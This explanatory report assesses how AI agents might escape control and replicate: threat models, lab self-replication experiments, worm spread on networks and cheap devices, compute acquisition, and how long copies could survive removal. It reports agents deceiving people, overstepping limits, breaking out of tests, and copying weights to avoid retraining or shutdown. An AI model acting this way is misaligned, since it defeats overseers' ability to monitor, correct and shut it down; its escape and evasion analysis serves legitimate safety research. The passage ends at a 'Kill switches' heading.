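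The balance also depends on the target. A large software company can run the best models on its own code and send updates to most of its customers within weeks. Nobody may ever do the same for an old television box or, in Papernot's examples, a coffee shop's computer or a laptop kept in a basement. Human attackers used to ignore such machines because breaking into them was not worth the time. An agent has the time, and Papernot expects it to use them as a base for attacks on more valuable targets.

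## The case that more general systems would get loose first

The unwatched machines that worry Papernot could not run the strongest AI models. People who expect a general system to escape first doubt that it would have to run on them, because it could earn money and rent better ones. A hacking agent loses a stolen computer when the owner notices the theft, but a firm that rents out processors has little reason to turn away a paying customer.

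METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a threat model of this kind, called "rogue replication", in November 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes much the same danger, of AI systems "generating their own revenue and using it to run copies of themselves". The system finds somewhere to run, earns money and spends it on more copies, which also earn money.

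Whether the population of copies grows depends on the profit margin. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a copy costs $50 a day to run and earns $60. Five copies then earn enough extra to pay for a sixth, and the population doubles about every four days. If each copy earns $51, doubling takes about five weeks, and at $49 the population shrinks. Copies would also compete for work, which would reduce the margin as they multiplied. The money might come from freelance programming, fraud or theft. A system with many skills has more ways to earn more than it costs to run, and can switch to another source of income when one fails.

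METR gave low priority to a separate threshold for replication. It preferred to measure general autonomy, meaning how long and complicated a task a model can finish by itself. Anthropic made a similar choice in its policy.

### How replication left the companies' lists of triggers

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish policies that name dangerous capabilities and commit the company to stronger safeguards once a model has them. Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, included autonomous replication and adaptation among these capabilities. In October 2024 the company made it a "checkpoint" instead, which leads to more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require the safeguards. Anthropic said it had set the original threshold partly to have something in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since concluded that the levels of ability it first had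 in mind would not call for the next tier of protection.

The checkpoint tests general ability. A model reaches it by completing, without help, a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic thought the ability to do such tasks might precede both replication and automated AI research, so testing for it could give early warning of either.

Agents are now well beyond that level. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering March to June, describes agents completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided the results are easy to check. Anthropic's notes on changes to the policy (2026) record a complete rewrite in February and a version 3.3 in May. They discuss thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI research, but mention no return of a replication trigger. They also show that general ability is hard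 to measure. In February the company judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating research, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) split up several risks that the company had previously grouped under "model autonomy". AI self-improvement became a "tracked" category, which can trigger safeguards, while replication became a "research" category, which OpenAI studies without setting a threshold. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it did not track replication because its account of how the harm would come about was not mature enough, but that it might do so later.

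OpenAI's definition also excludes replication that uses capabilities in the tracked categories, which include cybersecurity. An agent that spread by breaking into computers would therefore fall under the cybersecurity rules, which do trigger safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity needs protection against misuse before its release, and protection against misalignment before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally. So OpenAI kept a trigger that covers spread by hacking and set aside the more general one.

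OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, comes closer to the view that more general systems would get loose first. It sorts loss-of-control risk into three tiers, and only the top tier's examples include gaining resources "against active countermeasures". That tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory and still uses the *Preparedness Framework* alongside them.

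Neither company's decision is strong evidence about which kind of system will escape first. Both predate the 2026 experiments in which agents copied themselves between machines. A company's policy also governs only its own models, so it is unlikely to include a rule about someone else's worm running a downloaded model.

### What METR found inside the companies

Better evidence comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR asked whether those models could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running "without human knowledge or permission". It organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity.

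METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very robust. It later explained that the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant size from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a priority.

The abilities behind this result were uneven. Agents did well on work with a clear test of success, including finding software vulnerabilities, but were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's moves. As for motive, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

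The process favoured the companies in some ways. Any of them could have withdrawn without METR revealing it, so the report might omit a company that had embarrassing results. Companies could also remove private details, and METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and did not consider central. METR stands by its conclusions, which are unusually well informed because it saw the models' unedited reasoning.

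METR also expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust within months. The break-in at Hugging Face followed in July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack that lasted several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. The break-in fits the idea of a rogue deployment only loosely, because OpenAI launched the agents itself but did not authorize what they went on to do.

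More cases came to light on 5 August. Constantin (2026) reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* that one agent had faked identities to plant malware and another had broken into a real website. Stokel-Walker noted in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that the agents in the British tests ran on models from both companies. The problem was therefore not unique to one developer's training.

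In METR's assessment, rogue deployments remained fragile because the agents lacked the means to strengthen them. If limited ability holds such agents back, better models will raise the risk unless safeguards also improve. This is the best current argument for watching the most capable systems first.

### Escaping from a company and being let out

A rogue deployment inside a company has not yet escaped, because it runs on processors the company can turn off. To get out, the agents would have to copy their weights out, and OpenAI protects its unreleased weights with encryption, monitoring and a requirement that several people approve access. The agents would then need enough processors elsewhere to run a very large model. An operator who releases an agent built on an open-weight model skips these steps, but starts with a weaker model.

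| | Escape from inside a company | Release into the world |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Among the strongest in existence | Usually an open-weight model that is less capable |
| Weights | The agent has to get them out | The operator already has a copy |
| People's wishes | The company wants the agent stopped | The operator wants it to run, at least at first |
| Monitoring | Company staff and automated monitors | Whatever the owners of the attacked machines have |
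| Shutting it down | The company can cut off its own processors | Defenders must find the copies on many people's machines |

The careless developer belongs mostly in the first column and the criminal group in the second. A state could combine the two by stealing a leading model and running it without the developer's monitoring. Companies guard against theft, but Anthropic's May 2025 security standard was aimed at thieves other than states and did not cover sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a government. With stolen weights, a state's hackers would have a general model that nobody at the company could switch off.

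### Whether the most able system would be the first out

The argument for general systems is that AI agents already do the hacking part of an escape well, but lack the judgement to stay hidden, deal with people who are hunting them and recover when a plan fails. These abilities improve as models become more capable overall, and a few companies have the most capable models before anyone else does. The first system able to survive on its own should therefore be a general one, in one of those companies.

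METR's findings support the early steps of the argument, since the agents were good at finding vulnerabilities and poor at stealth and strategy. The last step is weaker, because the first system able to escape also needs an opportunity, so it may not be the first to escape. The companies have monitors and security teams, and they strongly want to avoid a scandal. Far more people can run an open-weight model, many of them with no one checking what they do.

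To illustrate with invented numbers, if four companies each ran a 5% risk per year of an agent escaping for good, the chance of at least one escape would be about 19%. For a thousand operators of open-weight agents, each with a risk of one in a thousand, the chance would be about 63%. It would be about 10% if each operator's risk were one in ten thousand. The comparison depends almost entirely on the risk per open-weight operator, which nobody has measured.

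This calculation also treats the thousand operators as independent, which makes the reply look stronger than it is. Most of them would be using the same few models. If those models could not start new copies faster than defenders removed them, a thousand attempts might fail for the same reason. Having many operators makes success more likely only if some of them have an agent that is nearly good enough or a badly defended target.

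Open-weight models are also improving. If they trail the leading models by only months, the first company with a model able to escape will be alone in having one for only a short time. If no escape happens in that time, the same ability reaches a much larger group of people who take fewer precautions. By then the open-weight model may also be quite general. The most likely compromise between the two views is that someone outside the leading companies sends out a broadly capable model to hack.

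### What would change people's minds

The argument that more general systems would get loose first would be weaker if a modest open-weight agent lasted for weeks on networks whose owners were trying to remove it, especially if its operator had tried to recall it and failed. The Toronto worm is not an example, since nobody was trying to remove it. The argument would also be weaker if agents with poor strategic judgement kept surviving through large numbers or by choosing neglected machines, because the abilities METR found lacking would then be less necessary than they seem.

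The prediction that hacking agents will get loose first can be tested. If open-weight models reach the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, criminals use them freely for a year or two, and every agent they release is gone within days, hacking skill will look insufficient for uncontrolled spread. A rogue deployment that survived a determined shutdown effort by a leading AI company would be stronger evidence that more general systems will get loose first, particularly if it copied its weights outside the company. METR tentatively planned to repeat its assessment in late 2026, and a finding that internal agents could now withstand such an effort would strengthen that case before any escape took place.

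Evidence about general models will come in faster than evidence about narrower hacking agents, so the public record will tend to overstate the share of incidents that general models account for. When an agent misbehaves inside a leading company, there are logs, investigators and some pressure to publish. A criminal's failed worm may leave only a few odd files on a machine that someone later wipes. People on both sides should allow for this bias when they count cases.

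## Can a hacking agent copy itself from machine to machine?

Laboratory experiments suffer less from this bias, because researchers choose the conditions and count both failures and successes. By late 2026 several groups had seen AI agents break into computers and leave working copies of themselves behind, on networks that researchers had built for the purpose. But every group made some part of the job easier than it would be for a real attacker. That part differed between experiments, so the success rates mean little without details of each set-up.

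### Early tests of separate skills

RepliBench, published by Black and colleagues in 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 families. The tasks cover four abilities: obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's weights out of the system that stores them, setting the model up on new computers, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families.

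That score was generous, because it measured the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. A model that succeeds once in fifteen tries would score about 50%. The tests also measured each skill separately, but an agent that got through each of four steps half the time would complete all four only about 6% of the time. Black and colleagues found the models good at getting computing power but weaker at copying themselves onto it and staying there. They concluded that none of the five models posed a credible threat yet, though all were improving quickly.

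Xudong Pan's team at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole copying process. Air and colleagues report that an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, using a simple harness, succeeded in 70% of the Fudan team's attempts. The researchers had given the agent direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to hack anything. It only had to do routine computer administration, such as moving files, starting programs and working out why one had failed to start. The result showed that a mid-sized model anyone could download was able to copy itself, but the experiment didn't test whether an agent could get into the machine in the first place.

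### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues combined hacking and self-copying in one experiment in May 2026. Each run of their main experiment put two simulated computers on an isolated network, one holding the agent and the other running a website with a single planted flaw. One prompt told the agent to exploit the site, find login details for the machine and set up a full copy of the model and its harness there, and the agent then worked alone.

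The researchers tracked eight milestones, four for breaking in and four for copying. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a question. The table shows how many runs reached each milestone, excluding runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen is a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the last number in each name gives the model's size in billions of weights.

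| Milestone | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the website | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Obtained login details | 100% | 97% | 72% | 58% |
| Logged in to the machine | 100% | 97% | 66% | 58% |
| Gained full control of it | 100% | 97% | 64% | 58% |
| Found the model's files | 97% | 97% | 26% | 56% |
| Copied the weights across | 22% | 97% | 19% | 56% |
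| Started the model | 11% | 94% | 19% | 33% |
| New copy answered | 6% | 81% | 19% | 33% |

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, broke in every time but produced a working copy in only 2 of 36 runs. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced one in 29 of 36. Almost all the improvement came after the break-in, in moving a very large file and getting unfamiliar software to run. These are ordinary engineering skills that AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve. Limiting a model's hacking ability would not necessarily limit its ability to copy a model.

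Most of Qwen3.5-122B's runs failed when it moved from hacking to copying. The researchers had the open-weight models launch a second agent for the copying, to keep either agent from running out of working memory. In half the runs where Qwen3.5-122B gained full control, the second agent never started. When it started but failed, the cause was usually a full working memory or a file transfer that timed out. Air and colleagues therefore blame the set-up more than the model for those failures, and expect a better harness to raise success rates.

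### What the success rates measure

The Claude and GPT models could not copy themselves, so they copied Qwen3.5-122B instead. The next table shows how much counting refusals changes the results.

| Model | What it copied | Refused | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 14% | 16% | 14% |
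| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 10% | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 56% | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 62% | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 0% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 19% | 33% | 27% |

The 81% success rate for Opus 4.6 applies only to the first jump. The copy it leaves behind is a Qwen model, so the next jump would succeed at Qwen's lower rate unless Opus 4.6 kept directing the attack from its developer's servers.

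Air and colleagues stress that Qwen3.6-27B, which runs on a single processor, matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33%. But the samples were small, at 16 successes in 48 runs against 12 in 36, so either true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from the low twenties to the high forties. The two models also did different jobs. GPT-5.4 had to move about 119 gigabytes and did all the work in one session, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller file and had a second agent to help.

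Comparing two generations of one model gives firmer evidence of progress. Qwen3.5-35B gained full control of the target in 36% of the runs it did not refuse, and its successor, the same size, did so in 81%. Copying improved less, from no successes in 25 runs to 4 in 31.

### From one copy to the next

A worm's copies must be able to attack other machines themselves. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the state of a hijacked machine exactly as the agent had left it, then launched a new attack from there on a target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of attempts at this second hop. At the third hop, it refused 78% of runs and succeeded in 6% of the rest, or about 1% of all runs.

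Multiplying the success rates for the three hops, without refusals, gives a chain about one chance in a thousand of getting that far if each copy has only one try. But a real worm's copies could keep trying, and at a 6% success rate a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce another. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so 17 attempts would take about 8 to 17 hours if failures took as long as successes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, so even a 6% rate could let an agent multiply if it had a steady supply of machines as weak as those in the test, with processors able to run the model.

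In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new attack. In a stricter version, the agent had to launch its successor itself after checking that the new copy worked. Qwen3.5-122B produced a working copy in 2 of 32 such runs, and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16.

The researchers also ran a chain on real rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first machine, which included no attack code and no information about the later targets. The agent broke into the second machine, installed its weights and harness, passed on the prompt and started the copy. That copy then did the same to the third machine. The researchers stopped the chain once the fourth machine had a working copy, which took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop.

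This one successful chain shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often an attempt would succeed. The researchers also set up each machine so that the target's name in the prompt led to the next machine, and the agent never had to search for a victim.

### How easy the targets were

Every target in these tests had one easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a company would normally add. Each website also stored login details for the machine it ran on. Air and colleagues acknowledge that real sites rarely do this, so an attacker would usually need several more steps to get from the website to the machine. Jamieson O'Reilly of Dvuln, quoted in Futurism, described the test environments as "like soft jelly in many cases". He expected much less alarming results in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

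Air and colleagues reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, not the break-in itself, and they cite separate evidence that models are getting better at hacking. This is a fair defence of the copying results, but not of the combined success rates, which would fall on harder targets even if copying stayed just as easy.

The researchers used general-purpose harnesses, did not tune them for any of the open-weight models, and trained no model for the task. These choices put the agent at a disadvantage. A state or a well-funded criminal group would probably build a specialized harness, tune it for its chosen model, and train that model for the task.

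### A week on a mixed network

Guan and colleagues tested whether an agent could find its own way through a varied network, which the Palisade experiment had not done. Their 33 virtual machines included Linux servers, Windows systems and simulated household and office devices. Some ran old software with published flaws, and others had faults such as default passwords or careless settings. None ran antivirus software or an active firewall. In each of 15 trials, the researchers released the worm from one machine and left it alone for seven days.

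On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and installed copies of itself on 20.4. Its copies made further copies for an average of about five generations, and two trials reached a seventh. According to the paper's summary, the worm exploited 73.8% of the network and copied itself to 61.8%. The second figure is right, but the first should be 70%. It appears to come from dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified instead of the 33 machines. The error is minor, but comparisons with other agents should use 70%.

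Only 44% of the worm's attempts gave it full control of a machine. In two-thirds of the failures, it found the right weakness and chose a suitable technique but wrote faulty code. Retries by other copies made up for many of the failures, and the copies shared any passwords they found. On the three machines with flaws that became public after the model's training, 41 of 67 attempts succeeded.

The worm was meant to run its model on captured machines with good graphics processors, and five of the 33 machines were treated as having them. But the researchers had only 30 processors and wanted to run several networks at once, so in the week-long trials a shared pool of laboratory processors ran the model for every copy. When the worm captured one of the five stronger machines, it launched more copies but did not have to set up the model there.

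Guan and colleagues tested that step separately on machines with real processors attached, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts (68.8%). They argue that the shared pool did not raise the number of machines the worm reached, because a copy that failed to set up a model could always use one already running. They accept that the pool may have made the worm faster than one starting from a single processor.

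Together, the two tests make it plausible that a worm could keep itself running on stolen processors, but neither test followed a worm that had to do so for a week. Most of the 20.4 copies would not meet the strict definition of self-replication, because they depended on a model running elsewhere. The 61.8% measures how far the worm's program spread, which matters to the owners of the machines, but it is less useful for estimating how many independent AI systems an attack would leave behind.

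Installation was also easier than in the Palisade tests. The model kept making mistakes installing its software on unfamiliar systems, so the researchers built tools that handled most of the work. The worm's 88% success rate at copying itself depended on these tools, so it is weak evidence that a small model could work out the installation alone. A criminal or a state could supply similar tools, but a careless developer's agent would have only the tools it found or wrote itself.

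An uncontrolled outbreak usually speeds up, because each new copy becomes another source of copies. The Toronto worm spread at a fairly steady pace, then slowed when only the difficult machines remained. The fixed pool of processors may have limited its speed, and a 33-machine network is also too small for much acceleration. The trials are therefore a poor guide to how fast such a worm would spread on a network of thousands.

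The worm changed its own code several times after failed attempts, so the researchers could no longer rely on its logs and checked every machine independently. They had put the barriers around the network in a layer of software that the worm could not reach. An off switch built into the agent would be unreliable for the same reason as the logs, since the agent might alter or break that code while trying to fix something else.

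### Spreading to cheap devices

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman looked at hardware far weaker than the Toronto worm's processors. They tested the parts of the problem separately.

Researchers tested whether a useful model could run on cheap gadgets. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that they split a Google model with 26 billion weights across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the model, so each ran a small slice of it. People did the setup by hand, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese financial news article.

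Together, the 15 boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. If breaking into one machine took 300 calls to the model and each reply ran to 500 tokens, writing the replies alone would take the boxes about four and a half days. The number of calls and the reply length are invented, but the result fits the researchers' expectation that such an agent would need days to double its numbers.

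In another test, on unfamiliar hardware, an open-weight model with only 9 billion weights got a small model running on eight of nine types of machine. Nolan also reports that when each copy left notes for its successors, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation of copies to as high as 84% in later ones. An ordinary worm repeats its mistakes until its author releases a new version, but copies that keep notes could improve as they spread, without anyone retraining the model.

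The third test was the closest to a worm. Zhou and Freeman set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices, put the agent on one and told it to spread. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model that completed every step. Models with up to 30 billion weights could do many of the steps but made mistakes when carrying them out in sequence.

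However, 华尔街见闻 reports that GLM-5.2 was spreading a different model, with 8 billion weights, rather than copying itself. The Palisade tests of Claude and GPT have the same limitation. None of the smaller models that could plausibly run on such devices completed the chain. The spreading test also did not use the television boxes, so no agent has yet gone from one real box to another.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that Anthropic had engineered the experiment to succeed and still failed to demonstrate what its headline claimed. He objected that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, and that the researchers had told the agents to spread and left the target machines accessible without a password.

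The complaint about passwords is the strongest, and the researchers largely accept it. Saxton (2026) notes in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* that they call their results an upper bound for this reason and state, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". The Kimwolf botnet showed that weak security on household gadgets is a real problem, but we cannot tell from the test how many devices an agent could get into. Kurtzer's point about instructions matters less for a hacking agent, whose operator would give it the same instructions, than for an agent that might spread without being told to.

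Saxton also tried a much smaller model, with a billion weights, on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules but also tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one hobbyist's test and did not measure hacking ability, but it shows how unreliable a model can be when it is small enough to fit easily on a single cheap device.

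### Whether an agent would copy itself unasked

The experiments since May described so far all tested capability, because the researchers told the agents to replicate. Propensity is harder to measure, since a researcher has to give the agent an opportunity to copy itself, and perhaps a reason, without telling it to.

WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes one such study by Pan's team. Of 32 models, 11 copied themselves when they received prompts like "prevent yourself from being killed", which supply a motive but leave the model to choose the method. The other 21 may not have tried, or may have tried and failed, so 11 is best read as a minimum for the number of models that could copy themselves in that set-up. WIRED also reports that in more recent experiments, Pan saw models hack into remote systems and copy themselves to gain resources after only a little prompting.

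Air and colleagues summarise several studies that looked more directly at whether models try to copy themselves. Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines under operational pressure, and more than half tried to replicate. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning they would be replaced. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

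The same model almost never did this in the control condition, without the added documents, so the behavior depended heavily on the situation. Similarly, Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its own tests, even though models' measured ability to copy themselves rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

That finding dates from December 2025, before agents began breaking out of tests and into other people's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models did this. Those incidents do not contradict the institute's finding, because breaking into a system is different from copying a model onto it. But they make it easier to imagine an agent copying itself as a step towards some other goal, especially if it needed more computing power to finish a task.

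For a state or criminal group, the question is mostly whether the model will obey, and refusals have been an unreliable obstacle. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs at the first hop, none at the second and 78% at the third. Air and colleagues found that the refusals depended on how they described the task. Even at 78%, an operator would need only four or five launches on average to get one that proceeded. Refusals could slow a worm more than they slow its operator, though, because no one is there to retry when a new copy refuses on a distant machine, unless the harness does so automatically.

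With a careless developer, who never asks an agent to copy itself, the agent's propensity to do so unasked matters most. Air and colleagues think this propensity may grow as companies train agents to pursue longer tasks, because an agent is more likely to finish a long task if it keeps running and has more computers. They accept that current systems may have no lasting drive to replicate, and the institute's tests up to 2025 had found no sign of this propensity.

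## Could its copies find computers to run on and survive removal?

An agent that is able and inclined to copy itself still needs computers to run the copies on. The number of copies grows if each one makes, on average, more than one new working copy before someone removes it, and shrinks if each makes fewer than one. Epidemiologists call the equivalent average for diseases the reproduction number.

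### How many targets each copy needs

For a hacking agent, the reproduction number R is roughly

R = n × p

where n is the number of suitable machines that a copy attacks before its removal, and p is the chance that an attack leaves a working copy behind. A suitable machine has a weakness the agent can use and a processor that can run its model. R exceeds one only if n is greater than 1 ÷ p.

The experiments by Air and colleagues give values for p, but only for easy targets without defences. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of the first-jump runs that it did not refuse, so each copy would have to attack more than five suitable machines on average to make one new copy. The table's last column assumes that one reachable machine in 1,000 is suitable, which is an invented figure because nobody has measured the real one.

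| Test | Success rate | Suitable machines needed per copy | Machines to examine if 1 in 1,000 is suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first jump | 33% | 3 | 3,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first jump | 19% | 5.3 | 5,300 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, second jump | 9% | 11 | 11,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third jump | 6% | 17 | 17,000 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, third jump, counting refusals as failures | 1.4% | 70 | 70,000 |

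Claude Opus 4.6 would need only 1.2 suitable machines at its 81% success rate, though that rate applies only to the first jump.

The table allows a copy one attempt per machine, which is probably too strict. With three independent attempts at 19% each, a copy would succeed on 47% of suitable machines, so it would need about two of them on average for one success. A second attempt might work if the first failed because the working memory was full or a file transfer was slow. Retries would help much less against a defence that blocks every attempt in the same way, and they would make the copy easier to notice.

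Time is a looser limit, because each replication in the tests took 30 to 60 minutes and intruders often go undetected for much longer. Mandiant (2026), a security company that investigates break-ins, found that the median intrusion in 2025 lasted 14 days before detection, up from 11 the year before. A copy that worked through its targets one at a time could make 336 to 672 attempts in 14 days. Even a copy that defenders found after one day would have had time for 24 to 48.

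The median may, however, overstate how long the agent could stay hidden. *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report, describes a split between criminals who want immediate impact and spies who want to stay hidden. The median rose largely because some intruders settled in edge devices, such as routers, which usually lack standard monitoring. A router is a good hiding place but cannot run a model with 27 billion weights. A server whose graphics processors suddenly start running around the clock is more likely to be noticed.

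Air and colleagues also think the hardest step outside a laboratory is probably finding servers that have the right processors, are reachable and have a flaw that current open-weight models can exploit. They did not test this step.

### How many suitable machines there are

The nearest available figures are for servers that run Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models, and have been left reachable from the internet. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) counted about 25,000 of them in April 2026 using Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. Cisco Talos had found 1,139 by the same method in September 2025. This 22-fold rise in seven months is so steep that part of it may come from changes in what Shodan detects. Censys, another company that scans the internet, also reported growth in its preliminary 2026 findings, which cover AI tools more broadly (eSecurity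 Planet, *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%*).

These counts are a poor measure of how many machines an agent could take over. Ollama runs small models on ordinary laptops, so many of the servers may lack a strong processor, and an attacker who can reach a server may not be able to take control of it. But scans miss the well-equipped machines inside company networks, which an agent could reach after breaking in. A server that answers anyone's questions also lets an agent use a model without installing one. *Silent Brothers*, a SentinelLABS study of exposed Ollama servers, points out that these servers lack the central monitoring and abuse prevention of commercial AI services.

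However many suitable machines there are, an agent would spread more slowly as it used them up. If R starts at two, growth stops once copies or repairs have made half the suitable machines unavailable, because each copy then finds only half as many targets. If R starts at three, growth stops at two-thirds. If a tenth of the 25,000 exposed servers were suitable, an agent with a starting R of two would level off at about 1,250 copies. That would be a serious incident for the servers' owners, but far smaller than botnets of a million devices.

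### Ways around the shortage

Smaller models could run on more machines. Epoch AI, a research group, found that one top gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its data end in August 2025, and it cautions that developers often tune small models to do well on particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap between open-weight and closed models at six to seven months in October 2026, although this covers open-weight models of any size.

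An operator can also shrink a model by storing its weights less precisely. The HACCA report gives the example of a 32-billion-weight model that shrinks from about 65 gigabytes to 20, which is still more than 5,000 times the size of WannaCry. Smaller models are usually worse at hacking, so an agent that uses one to reach more targets may succeed less often. Qwen3.6-27B, though, did better than the much larger Qwen3.5-122B at the first jump.

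Pooling, which the Toronto worm's design relied on, is another way to get by with few good processors. If one strong machine runs the model for 20 weak ones, the agent holds 21 machines but needs only one good processor. If defenders remove the strong machine, though, the agent stops running on the other 20 unless they can connect to a replacement. The agent could therefore spread to many devices while the number of independent copies fell. The HACCA report also predicts problems with running a model across a botnet of gaming computers, because the hardware varies and the connections are slow and irregular.

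Stolen cloud accounts ease the shortage more than either of these, since an agent with a working account can order a suitable processor instead of searching for one. Universities and national laboratories are attractive targets because they have a lot of computing power and their security is often weaker. Cloud companies look for sudden jumps in usage and can close an account quickly, but an agent might keep stealing new ones. If it stole ten a day and each lasted three days, it would have about 30 at any time.

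Stolen money could also pay for processors. Air and colleagues put the rent for a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B at $1 to $2 an hour. At $2 an hour, running one copy costs about $17,500 a year, so a theft of $50,000 would support it for nearly three years. The HACCA report treats laundering as the main difficulty. Criminals can move sums below about $50,000 per victim through money mules, who receive and forward funds, sometimes without knowing why. Larger sums are harder to launder, though cryptocurrency makes it easier. The North Korean hackers who stole $1.5 billion from an exchange laundered $160 million of it within 48 hours.

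At $2 an hour each, $160 million would rent about 9,000 processors for a year. But Hyperbolic, one service that lets software agents pay in cryptocurrency, advertised only hundreds of its high-end chips. The big cloud companies have far more, but they check their customers' identities. So an agent with plenty of stolen money might still struggle to spend it on computing power, at least until the less strict marketplaces grow.

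A state can supply processors for as long as it controls the agent, and a criminal group can probably afford a few. A careless developer's agent starts with whatever computing its permissions allow, which could be a laptop or a large company's cloud account. Once an operator loses control, the agent has to find its own processors when the original supply runs out.

### How long botnets have lasted

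Botnets differ widely in how hard they are to remove. Mumblehard, which infected more than 4,000 Linux machines, received commands from a single internet address and had no backup. Taking over that address was enough to stop it, according to Trend Micro's *Mumblehard Botnet That Targeted Linux Systems Has Been Shut Down*, though the malware had been around for about five years by then.

Emotet was larger and had operators who could rebuild it. It appeared in 2014 and eventually infected more than 1.6 million computers. Police in eight countries took over its servers in January 2021 and used them to remove the program from infected machines, but it was back by November.

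The gang behind the Conficker worm largely abandoned its botnet, but hundreds of thousands of machines still carried the worm years later because their owners had never cleaned or replaced them.

The Mozi botnet is the closest parallel to an agent spreading across household gadgets. It got into cameras and routers through weak or default passwords, and its machines passed instructions to one another without a central server. Antoniuk reports in *A 'kill switch' deliberately shut down notorious Mozi botnet, researchers say* that it infected more than 1.5 million devices after its discovery in 2019. Chinese police arrested its alleged developers in 2021. According to SecurityWeek, the security company that helped them warned that the botnet's decentralized design would probably keep it alive. Mozi kept infecting thousands of devices a day until August 2023.

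This record shows that a program can outlive the arrest or departure of the people who made it. But the bots in these networks were tiny and used little computing power, so the machines' owners had little reason to notice them. An agent that keeps a large model running on an expensive graphics processor gives the processor's owner a reason to investigate. Mozi and Conficker are therefore better guides to lightweight agents on neglected devices than to self-contained copies on servers.

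A dormant copy is a partial exception because it could sit on a disk without using a processor. The HACCA report suggests that an agent might hide such backups and activate them when defenders destroy the working copies. If the model is public, the agent may need to save only its harness and instructions, which take up very little space. In some of Air and colleagues' experiments, agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them across, although nobody had suggested it.

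### Kill switches

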